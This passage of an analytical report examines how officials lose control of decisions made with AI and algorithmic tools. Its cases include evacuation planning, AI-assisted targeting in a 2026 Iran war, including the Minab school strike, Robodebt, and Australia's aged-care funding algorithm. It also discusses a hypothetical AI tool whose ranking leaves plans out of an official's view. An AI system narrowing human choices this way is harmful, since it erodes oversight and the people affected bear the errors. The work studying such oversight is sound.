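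The office would have to supervise the test, because in one of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and stricter instructions only partly helped. The office would also have to promise officials that their scores won't affect pay or promotion, or they will have a reason to cram.

Suppose a study compares how accuracy changes among 60 officials in teams that have the tool and 60 in teams that don't. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups' changes would be about 4 percentage points either way, and somewhat more if members of the same team tend to improve or decline together. A study of this size could detect a large loss of accuracy but not a small one, so smaller offices would need to pool their results.

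New recruits need a separate comparison. The office could randomly choose half of them to spend their first six months without the tool, then test everyone unaided at the end of the year. It should also count how many people can handle each type of claim, because the average score can be high even if only two officials, both about to retire, still understand self-employed income.

The same trial could test a remedy by having half the teams with the tool, again chosen at random, do one day of unaided casework every fortnight. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* points out that an aviation regulator encouraged pilots to practise but did not measure the practice, and an office that ordered practice days without testing them would also be unable to tell whether they worked.

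Once every team has the tool, the office has no comparison group. It should therefore keep a few teams without the tool for as long as it reasonably can. If the tool clearly improves decisions, withholding it will be hard to justify to the claimants those teams serve, and the comparison may end too soon to measure the slowest kinds of skill loss.

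## AI in defence and emergency planning

People who plan evacuations or military operations can rarely be tested on dozens of past cases. A benefits office can test its officials this way because it handles thousands of similar claims and experienced colleagues can review the answers, but a town may order one large evacuation in a generation. The Los Angeles caseworkers couldn't tell how accurate their chatbot was after 45 questions, and a planner may have to judge an AI system after seeing two or three of its plans.

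Officials also get feedback on their decisions late or not at all. After a flood, planners can see whether the forecast was right, but not how many people would have died under a different plan. After an air strike, it may take weeks to learn who was in the building, and the people who chose the target may never find out.

Plans pass through several people. An analyst might identify a site, a planner add it to a list and a commander approve the list. Suppose each of them misses 30% of errors. If they check independently, only 2.7% of errors get past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if they all rely on the same out-of-date database entry, the second and third people will tend to miss whatever the first one missed, and the figure could be close to 30%, about the same as if only one person had checked.

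Before opening a file, a caseworker usually knows the possible decisions, such as granting or refusing a claim. But planners have to think of the options, and software can now do some of this for them.

### How a planner can lose control of the choice

A planner can sign every decision and still lose much of the control. In a hypothetical case, a river will flood a town tonight, and an evacuation must start within four hours to work. Staff need three hours to collect forecasts, road reports and shelter information and draft plans, so the duty officer has one hour to choose. A system that drafts the plans in ten minutes gives her nearly four hours. She could use the extra time to check the plans, or start the evacuation much sooner.

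Suppose an AI system scores evacuation plans by how many people each would get out in time, and shows an emergency officer the best three. A plan that sends the town's few buses to the nursing homes first would move fewer people overall, so it doesn't appear. The officer might have chosen that plan because the residents can't leave by themselves, but she never sees it.

The order in which an AI system lists evacuation plans can influence which one an official chooses. If the first plan is forecast to move 4,200 people and the second 4,100, the difference may be smaller than the error in the forecast. But nobody is likely to question her for choosing the first plan, while she may have to explain why she chose one forecast to move 100 fewer people.

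With nearly four hours, she could call the nursing homes and ask for a fourth plan. But if her superiors know that the system takes ten minutes and expect a decision in twenty, she has only ten minutes to choose. Before the system arrived, she had an hour. She can compare the three plans but hardly has time to think of another.

If an AI tool offers an emergency officer three plans and leaves out a fourth, such as one for a nursing home, the record will still show that the officer chose freely among three. An emergency agency could measure the effect of the omission in training exercises by including the nursing-home plan on a random half of the screens. If 40% of officers choose it when they see it, leaving it out changes about 40% of decisions, even though nobody has overridden an officer. Past floods and wildfires would suit these exercises because the agency knows where the water or fire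 went. The agency should also measure how much sooner officers order an evacuation with the tool, and how many more people would have escaped as a result.

### Identifying aircraft in seconds

Time pressure matters most in jobs such as air defence. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) notes that the military's established practice had been to default to the automated settings.

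The researchers tested how people use advice in a similar task, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they saw ten partly or fully obscured aircraft for seven or ten seconds each. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether the adviser had finished its testing and training.

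Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted about half of their first answers. If they switched only when the advice contradicted them, they switched in about 46% of disagreements.

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to be highest among people who knew a little about it. They combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index. It rose to 25% at higher scores, then fell to 16% at the top. The pattern fits their theory, but the differences are modest. The fall also depends on relatively few people, because three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, while the highest score was 0.86.

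Some switches corrected mistakes, so switching isn't the same as over-reliance. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected mistakes rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. This rise is better evidence than the switching rate that knowledge of AI helps people use its advice well, though people who know about AI may also differ in other ways.

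The participants also did barely better than guessing. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, where guessing would have scored 2.5, so those who deferred to the advice usually had little knowledge of their own to set aside. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the junior staff who identify aircraft, but trained staff should do far better at the task. Participants with a perfect practice score switched their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

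In the harder rounds, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch answers after AI advice. Those rounds gave participants less time, obscured the aircraft more, and always came last, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure. Participants also chose between two given answers and didn't have to come up with options themselves.

### Language models and war plans

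In military planning, a course of action is an outline plan for reaching an objective. *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Goecks and Waytowich in which a language-model system called COA-GPT produced courses of action much faster and matched the commander's intent more closely. The paper also describes a proposed workflow in which AI drafts the first options and human planners refine them. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists Thunderforge, a system that two US regional commands are piloting for wargames, courses of action and region-wide planning.

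If AI writes the first draft, the planner's choices depend on how the model responds when asked for options. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) studied this indirectly through a wargame, a simulated conflict in which people play the decision-makers. It compared national security experts with language models that simulated the players in the same two-move game about a US-China conflict. The experts and the simulated players agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. They differed systematically on the rest, and the differences depended on which model the researchers used.

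The simulated players' aggressiveness and the number of actions they took also depended on whether the researchers asked for actions directly or had the model write out a discussion first. The discussions contained little real exchange between players, and the models couldn't reproduce the effects of a player's background or personal preferences. A planning staff using such a model might therefore see more or less aggressive options because of a choice by whoever wrote the instructions.

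The experts' choices weren't a set of right answers, so the models' agreement with them on half the actions doesn't measure the models' accuracy. The experts also played without AI advice, so the study can't show whether they would have accepted the models' options. The models it tested are now old, and newer ones may behave quite differently.

More recent papers tend to describe planning tools without testing how staff make decisions with them. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), for example, sets out a design for software that generates courses of action automatically. A wargame could test how such software affects staff by giving half the teams the model's options at the start and the other half the same options only after they had drafted their own. If the first half considered a narrower range of plans, this would indicate that seeing the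 model's options early had limited their judgement.

### Faster targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, Maven identified the highest-priority targets and helped to choose the weapons. Maven therefore influenced which options officers saw and how those options ranked.

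US commanders said AI made operations in Iran much faster. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Another commander said threat warnings now reached aircraft in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. These figures come from the commanders who used the tools, but the benefit of faster warnings is easy to believe, since a crew can avoid a missile battery only if it hears about it in time.

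The pace of the strikes doesn't show how much time officers had to review each target. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people work at once and much of the review happens beforehand. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for years, and had reportedly added hundreds of new locations in the weeks before the war. That expansion probably put more pressure on reviewers than the pace of the strikes did. A team with 200 hours for review can spend two hours on each of 100 targets, but only 12 minutes on each of 1,000.

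In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former US official Steven Feldstein tells Newsweek that operators have very little time to confirm that targets are legitimate. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, says in the same article that AI can speed up an old kind of error if it just copies how the military already works. For example, if one target in 1,000 is a mistake, a list of 13,000 contains 13 mistakes, even if the software has not made any single target more likely to be wrong.

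Feldstein also argued that leaders had confused the number of strikes with progress towards winning. The flood system had a similar problem, since it counted only how many people each plan would move. A system that ranks targets can help an officer choose the next one, but its rankings don't show whether more strikes will achieve the government's aims.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children, according to a UN fact-finding mission quoted in Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside the base's compound. Air Force Times cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images,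 which showed that a wall had separated the two by 2016. The school had its own website.

In March, The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported the preliminary findings of a US military inquiry. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps to develop targets, had labelled the school building a military target when it passed the information to Central Command. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and blamed human error, as did sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Reviewers had little reason to doubt the old information unless they compared recent satellite photos with earlier ones.

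Later reports suggest that the military had chances to catch the error. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, says an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note because their computer systems weren't connected. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources, who said that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence and that this contributed directly to the strike. These accounts are all consistent with an old label surviving because nobody rechecked it.

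O'Connor says press reports citing US officials also blamed over-reliance on AI. This is much less certain, because it isn't clear that an AI system recommended the school. *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, a legal analysis from the Asser Institute, leaves open whether AI was used to identify the school. If CNN's sources are right, officials also ignored correct warnings about the age of the intelligence, which is a different failure from trusting a computer too much. They may still have trusted the wider process too much, for instance by assuming that any target on the system had passed a recent check.

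Reports also disagree about the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which was used with Maven. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times says it doesn't directly create targets and helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Central Command declined to tell The Washington Post (2026) what part AI had played.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say the investigating officer submitted a first report in April and Central Command then held on to it. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated US responsibility within a week. Months later, leaders had not ordered the standard third stage, an intelligence review that could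 help explain what went wrong.

The UN mission published its findings in September. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which isn't legally binding. If the missile hit its intended target, a wrong entry on the target list is a better explanation than a stray missile, but that doesn't show whether a person or a computer kept the entry on the list.

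The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reported in September that Central Command had tightened its procedures and was using AI more widely to verify intelligence. This could help if the AI uses evidence that the original label didn't reflect. For example, a program that compares new satellite images with old ones might have detected the wall between the school and the base. A program that relies on the same old database would probably repeat the mistake.

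## Inquiries and court rulings on who made the decision

The Pentagon has not published its account of the Minab strike, but several inquiries into civilian agencies have finished. Commissions and courts can make officials hand over emails and answer questions under oath, so they can often learn who controlled a decision as well as who signed it.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

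Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for welfare overpayments. A computer took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26, and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while unemployed, and so to owe money. Staff had previously checked apparent overpayments against payslips or employers' records, but the scheme left recipients to disprove the debt. The government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that removing "the human element" was a key factor in the harm, as quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, a report on another automated welfare system. The commission also criticised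 careless design and the suppression of concerns.

From 2013 the Dutch tax office used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit claims officials would check by hand, and the model took account of whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International found that these officials got no explanation of why the model had picked a family. They could still examine the receipts and contracts, and often found only a small error or a missing payment. But the tax office read the law as requiring it to reclaim the whole year's allowance even in these cases, which could mean tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed ministers, parliament, the tax office and the courts. The highest administrative court had already reversed its own reading of the law in 2019, holding that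 the tax office could reclaim a proportionate amount.

Neither scandal depended on sophisticated software. Robodebt calculated debts using simple division, and they would still have been unlawful if clerks had worked them out by hand, though clerks could hardly have produced so many. In the Dutch case, the model influenced which families officials investigated, while the harsh reading of the law determined what happened to them. Choosing families by lottery would have placed less of the burden on people with a migration background, but those chosen could still have been ruined. Dutch officials could read the file and families were still harmed, so putting a person back into the process is not always enough.

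### How Australia's aged-care tool sets funding

Since November 2025, an algorithm has determined how much support older Australians can get under Support at Home, the national programme that pays for care at home. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). An assessment delegate, the official with formal authority, then approves a funding level. The tool's algorithm is rules-based, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, which also reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025.

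The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, which runs the programme, described the algorithm in internal documents that it later released under freedom of information law. It works in three layers:

- what the person is able to do
- how well the person's needs are already being met
- "compounding factors", which make one case more complex than another with similar needs.

The government's Aged Care Rules spell out the first two layers. The compounding factors enter through regression equations (formulas fitted to data), which the Rules do not include. The tool is rules-based in that it applies a fixed procedure to every case, but part of that procedure is statistical. A separate algorithm sets each person's priority for Support at Home.

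The data came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without determining anyone's funding. It thought such a trial period was prudent for any system meant for funding. It did not review the model built from the data, and it said that whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker was outside its scope.

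Taylor Fry also found gaps in the data. Fewer than 3% of participants completed each of two incontinence scales and a depression scale, so each scale had at most about 660 responses. Most people probably didn't meet the criteria for those questions, but the low numbers left little evidence on people who did. Few participants took the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors how important the tests were. Taylor Fry urged the department not to act on the firm's opinions without validating the data further.

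The human decision-maker's role had shrunk by the time the new system started. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate hearing the government decided, in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, to remove the override. The removal took effect on 1 November 2025.

### The ban on overrides

The day before, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing had published a new assessment manual. Assessors could still override the tool to recommend residential care or a short-term service, such as end-of-life care, but not to change someone's level of ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4. The software still had an override button and asked for a reason when it was used, but the department planned to monitor its use and raise improper overrides with the organisations that employ assessors under contract.

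The department's staff prepared answers for worried assessors, explaining that the Aged Care Rules set the criteria for each level and do not let anyone approve a different one. Assessors could not override the result for First Nations people either, though they could choose culturally appropriate tests within the assessment. If a client, assessor or delegate disagreed with the result, the client or a registered supporter could ask in writing for a review within 28 days. A delegate could also request a correction within 42 days if someone had made an error in the assessment.

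This moves the work of objecting from a trained assessor to an old and often unwell person. The assessor may have seen many similar cases and know that the level is too low, but can't act on that knowledge. To object, the client has to know that the level is unusual, understand the right to a review, and write to the department in time.

The department argues that the ban keeps funding consistent. People with similar abilities and needs should get the same funding, and they won't if one assessor is more generous than another. Funding is also limited, so extra help for people with generous assessors may mean less for others. This argument is serious because assessors might override poorly. Most of the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm they were free to override.

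Consistency is different from accuracy. If ten people with the same needs should all get level 5, an algorithm that gives them all level 4 is perfectly consistent and always wrong. Assessors who give three of them level 4, four level 5 and three level 6 are inconsistent, but they are right four times and correct on average. To choose between the two, the department would have to know how far the algorithm's levels differ from what people need, which it can't learn from the number of assessments used to build the algorithm.

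Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* includes criticism that no studies have examined how well the assessments predict the services people go on to use or what happens to them. The article adds that the tool contains 11 separate tests whose errors compound. That argument is weaker, because an assessor uses only the tests that apply, and errors in different tests can partly cancel out. The article also suggests that the algorithm may systematically allocate less funding than experts would. That would be a more serious fault, but nobody has shown that it happens.

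Assessors still have some discretion over what they enter. The department told them that their clinical judgement matters because they use it to complete the assessment. An assessor who thinks a client needs level 5 could record "needs some help" as "needs a lot of help" to get the algorithm to assign that level. Polish job-centre clerks had the same opportunity, and Lipsky's account of frontline work suggests that some assessors will take it. If they do, the department will have replaced overrides it could count with altered answers it can't easily detect. The results would also depend on which assessors were willing to alter answers, undermining the consistency the ban was meant to protect.

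### What happened when people challenged the results

The Aged Care Guide, a website for older people and their families, reports that reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, and that another 215 requests for review were withdrawn and 102 had no legal standing.

Of the 224 decisions that reviewers either upheld or changed, they changed 59%. People who ask for a review usually have some reason to think there was a mistake, so this doesn't mean that 59% of all decisions were wrong. Counting the 317 other requests, reviewers changed 24%. Some people may have withdrawn their requests because the problem was solved, and others because they gave up or became too ill to continue.

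The reasons reviewers changed decisions also matter. If reviewers have to apply the same criteria as the delegate, they can change a level only by finding that an answer was wrong or out of date. A person whose answers were all accurate but whose level was still too low would lose the review. The figures could then show how often assessors recorded the wrong facts, but would be little help in judging whether the algorithm gives the right level when the facts are correct.

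By April 2026, families, assessors and advocacy groups had made hundreds of complaints about the tool, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an investigation that month. Critics objected that it covered the complaints and not the algorithm. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), two commissioners supported the investigation and called human oversight essential to protecting older people. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged-care advisory panel, compared the system to Robodebt, the Aged Care Guide reports.

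The comparison is only partly fair. Under Robodebt, the government claimed money using a method that the law did not allow, whereas the aged-care algorithm applies criteria that the government wrote into the Rules. An aged-care assessor also talks to every applicant. But in both cases, the government left affected people to find and prove the mistakes.

By early July 2026, the Senate had passed a bill from the opposition's Anne Ruston to restore the override, although the governing Labor party opposed it. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, then promised that the government would develop its own form of human oversight. The opposition replied that only legislation could guarantee it. SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026) reports that the promise did little to calm critics, who said the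 tool was leaving some people waiting too long.

The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) also includes flaws in the tool among several problems that the Inspector-General believes are too often speeding up older people's decline. The others include long waits, higher prices and the way the programme charges its clients. Anyone measuring the algorithm's harm will have to separate it from the harm caused by these other problems.

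### The Ombudsman's report

In a report on 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) explains that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the algorithm's result, even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. The first was to provide plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and public access to the business rules and algorithms. The second was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions.

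The Ombudsman warned that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official at the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing had written in an internal email that it was "not a black box model", and that independent experts could examine it. These statements can both be right, because the equations are simple enough for an expert to check, unlike the inside of a large language model, but only if the expert can see them. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the report came out. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use the information to reproduce anyone's result.

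Accounts of the testing also conflicted. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the department pointed to the 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. Yet the Aged Care Guide says it emerged at a Senate hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before it went into use. The 2023 trial tested the questions and collected data to build a classification system, but it couldn't test how people would fare once an algorithm set their funding and nobody could change the result. The Ombudsman also noted that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

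According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman did not check the algorithm's results against people's clinical needs or measure its error rate. The report is therefore good evidence that the department explained the system poorly and left no proper way to correct a bad result, but it doesn't show whether bad results are common. The findings about explanation and review would hold even if the algorithm were right 99% of the time, though the lack of an override would then harm far fewer people.

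The Ombudsman recommended a law to let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of 2027. A Senate committee published an interim report on the tool in November 2026.

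The new route's usefulness will depend on who can start it and on what the government considers exceptional. If only clients can start it, they will still have to recognise an unusual result. If assessors can refer a case, they will be able to use their knowledge again, although someone else will make the decision. A fault in the equations could give thousands of people a level that is slightly too low, and none of their cases would look exceptional.

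The department could test whether an override is worth having before deciding whether to allow one. Each delegate would record the level they would choose before the algorithm's level was shown to them. Experienced clinicians would then review a random sample of the disagreements without knowing which level was the delegate's. The ban would look much more reasonable if the clinicians sided with the algorithm nearly every time. If they usually sided with the delegate, the department would know roughly how many people it was giving the wrong support.

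### The cancelled humanities grants

The government openly shifted control over decisions in the aged-care system by changing the rules, whereas in a US case about humanities grants, control passed to people who had no legal authority.

The National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and archives, cancelled more than 1,400 grants in April 2025. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had chosen most of them. To find grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), one employee gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the projects and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer in under 120 characters, beginning with yes or no.

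The prompt didn't define DEI, and the words "at all" encouraged a yes answer on the slightest connection. Records from the lawsuit show that ChatGPT flagged a grant to replace a museum's heating and air-conditioning system, on the grounds that better conditions for the collection would help it reach diverse audiences. Someone who had read the application would probably have recognized that its purpose was to replace the equipment.

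Scholarly associations and writers sued, and in May 2026 a federal court in New York ruled against the government. The court concluded that DOGE employees had in effect made decisions about grants that Congress had reserved for the endowment's chair. The acting chair had written to the employees that it was their decision whether to stop funding the projects on a list. The termination letters carried his name, but the DOGE team prepared and sent them. The court also found that the cancellations violated the constitutional protection of free speech, because the government had chosen which grants to cancel based on the viewpoints it associated with them.

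The ruling on authority did not depend on AI. The two employees would also have lacked the power to cancel the grants if they had searched for keywords or read every application in full. A chair with the legal power to decide could have asked ChatGPT for advice and kept formal authority, although a decision based on one-line answers might have been unlawful for other reasons.

ChatGPT let two people with no background in the humanities sort a very large number of projects quickly, without relying on the agency's specialists. It also produced a short written reason for each answer, whereas an official who crossed out the same grants by hand might have left none. These reasons gave the plaintiffs an unusually clear record of why a project had attracted attention.

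Aghion and Tirole's model explains this case only in part. In their model, a boss accepts a subordinate's proposal because she doesn't know enough to choose for herself. Here, the DOGE employees weren't the acting chair's subordinates, and he could have asked his own staff, who knew the grants well. He seems to have deferred to the DOGE employees because they had the White House's backing. Better information about the grants, or a more accurate language model, would not have given him back control of the decision.

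### When rejecting advice takes more work

The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend immigration actions, and officers can reject its recommendations. But Privacy International obtained manuals for the tool which show that, when a recommendation is about someone's removal from the country, officers have to explain their decision in writing only if they reject it.

Suppose an officer needs one minute to accept a recommendation and six minutes to reject one, and 20 of every 100 recommendations are wrong. Accepting all 100 takes 100 minutes. Accepting the 80 good ones and rejecting the 20 bad ones takes 200 minutes, plus the time needed to tell them apart. An officer who does the job properly would complete at most half as many cases in the same time as a colleague who accepts everything, and a manager who looked only at completed cases would prefer the colleague.

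The Home Office replies that the tool helps staff prioritise their work and that a caseworker reviews every recommendation. There is also a reasonable case for asking officers to explain only their disagreements with the tool. The people who maintain it can use those explanations to find where its rules go wrong, whereas explanations for every acceptance would mostly repeat the same sentence.

Still, the department could get most of this benefit without making acceptance so much easier. It could ask officers for a short reason in a random tenth of acceptances, telling them whether a case was selected only after they had accepted. Officers would then need a reason for every acceptance, but would rarely have to write one down.

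The ICO, the data protection regulator, does not seem to have ruled yet on Privacy International's complaint, so the alleged effect of the written reasons remains unconfirmed. The Home Office could help settle the matter by publishing how often officers reject each type of recommendation and how often a later review or appeal shows that an accepted recommendation was wrong.

### Three ways to lose control of a decision

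In all three of these cases, the person with formal authority could have lost control over the result, but for different reasons.

| | Aged-care tool | IPIC | Humanities grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with formal authority | Assessment delegate | Immigration officer | Acting chair |
| What that person could do about a bad result | Correct errors in the answers, but not choose another level | Reject it and explain why in writing | Refuse to cancel the grant |
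| Who controlled the result | Mostly those who wrote the criteria and equations | Not known, because it depends on how often officers check | Two DOGE employees |
| What would return control | A legal power to substitute a decision | Making it about as easy to reject as to accept | The chair making the choice |

An acceptance rate would mean something different in each case. Delegates who follow the Rules accept the aged-care tool's level for ongoing home support every time, whether or not they trust it. A high acceptance rate for IPIC could mean that its recommendations are good, that officers are avoiding paperwork, or both. The humanities endowment might have shown no overrides, because the acting chair's name was on the letters and nothing in them recorded that he had left the choice to others.

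The cases also need different remedies. A law requiring a human signature would change nothing in the aged-care system, where a delegate already approves every level, or at the humanities endowment, where the acting chair's name was on every letter. Cutting the paperwork for rejections would help IPIC officers but not delegates, who have no power to reject. A general legal duty of human review can therefore fail even when an agency fully complies with it.

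Australian assessors knew that they had lost the power to override recommendations, and they complained within months. Officers who can still override but face a little extra paperwork may never notice that they reject fewer recommendations than they used to, and the people affected have no way of knowing. A paperwork requirement could therefore last much longer than an outright ban before anyone objects, even if it does as much harm.

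### Why scandals can't show how common the problem is

Inquiries examine systems that have already caused trouble and leave out those that work. These cases can therefore show how officials lose control, but not how often they do.

The selection also favours failures that affect many people in the same way. Robodebt made the same mistake in hundreds of thousands of cases, so its victims could recognise each other's stories, sue together and attract reporters. If a caseworker relies on a language model's summary that leaves out one important sentence, the mistake affects one person, who will probably never learn of it. Even a thousand such mistakes might not cause a scandal, because each would harm a different person in a different way. Public inquiries are therefore likely to find more failures of fixed rules than of language models, whichever is more common.

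Agencies also harm people without software, and the Dutch courts' and tax officials' overly harsh reading of a law did not depend on an algorithm. To find out whether decision support makes such failures more likely, researchers would have to compare similar programmes with and without it, including those that never made the news.

Auditors could start by drawing 40 systems at random from the 409 listed in Canada's federal register and checking whether officials can change each system's results, how often they do so, and what happens to people who complain. Even if auditors found no serious failures in the sample, as many as about 7% of the systems on the register, or nearly 30, could still have them. Auditors would need a larger sample to rule out rare but serious problems, and the register would have to include the systems that agencies are reluctant to discuss.

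## How the public sees authority when government uses AI

Inquiries can establish who controlled a decision, but few people read their reports. Most citizens form their own view of who is in charge. Governments rely on citizens to accept unfavorable decisions, and citizens see authority as legitimate if they think the decision-maker has the right to decide, even when they dislike the result. Most of the evidence on these perceptions comes from survey experiments that use vignettes about imaginary public services.

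### More trust, but less sense of control

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) treats the use of AI as a form of delegation. It uses principal-agent theory, the family of models that includes Aghion and Tirole's, with AI as the subordinate (the agent) and the public as the ultimate boss (the principal). The principal wants a capable agent, but an agent far more capable than the principal is hard to check or overrule.

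They expect three problems. People may be unable to find out how the AI reaches its decisions (assessability), the government may lose the staff and knowledge to work without it (dependency), and citizens may have no practical way to challenge a result (contestability). They predict that early gains will lead governments to use more AI until the public notices these problems and turns against it, a pattern they call "failure by success".

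The experiment included 1,198 people in the UK. Each read three scenarios, about tax returns, welfare claims and bail, each in one of five versions. One version described officials doing the work, and another described an AI system that brought faster results and other benefits. The other three repeated the benefits and added a paragraph about one of the problems. After each scenario, participants rated their agreement with two statements about trust in government and two about losing control. The averages below, on a scale from 1 to 7, come from the published estimates.

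| Version | Trust in government | Perceived loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits and poor contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits and poor assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

When people read only about the benefits of government AI use, they trusted the government more but also felt they had less control. After reading about any of the problems, they trusted the government less than when officials did the work, and about two thirds or more wanted the state to use less AI.

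### Could the wording explain the results?

The scenarios were slanted in favor of AI. In the versions without AI, tax officials made careless mistakes, welfare claimants waited for weeks, and judges were tired and inconsistent. The bail scenario also said that this inconsistency reduced trust in the courts, shortly before participants rated their trust in government. No version described officials who worked quickly and well, so trust may have risen because of the better service rather than the use of AI. One of the trust statements was about whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", and the promise of faster service would affect how participants rated it.

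But this slant makes the first loss of control more convincing, because people felt less in control even though the text criticised officials and praised the AI. The effect was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and for welfare alone it could be due to chance.

The paragraphs about problems were slanted the other way. The one about contestability in the tax scenario said that an "anonymous machine" made the most important decisions. One of the statements about control then said that "anonymous forces beyond my control" made decisions affecting the participant's life. Participants may simply have repeated what they had just read.

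The published results allow a partial test of this, because the word "anonymous" appeared only in that one paragraph. If the word made a difference, the contestability paragraph should have had an unusually large effect in the tax scenario. The table shows how much each version raised perceived loss of control, compared with having officials do the work.

| Version | Tax | Welfare | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|
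| AI with benefits | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Dependency added | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Poor contestability added | 1.44 | 1.14 | 1.01 |
| Poor assessability added | 1.50 | 1.34 | 1.16 |

In all three scenarios, the contestability paragraph had a slightly smaller effect than the other two. It fell short of their average by 0.06 points for tax, 0.13 for welfare and 0.17 for bail. The repeated word might therefore have added about a tenth of a point to an effect of 1.44, though this difference could be due to chance.

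A more serious weakness is that the paragraphs described bad government as well as AI. In them, agencies laid off their experts, appeals were slow and expensive, and a supplier refused to explain its product. People would probably feel powerless if an office without AI did the same things, but no version tested this, so the experiment can't separate reactions to AI from reactions to these faults.

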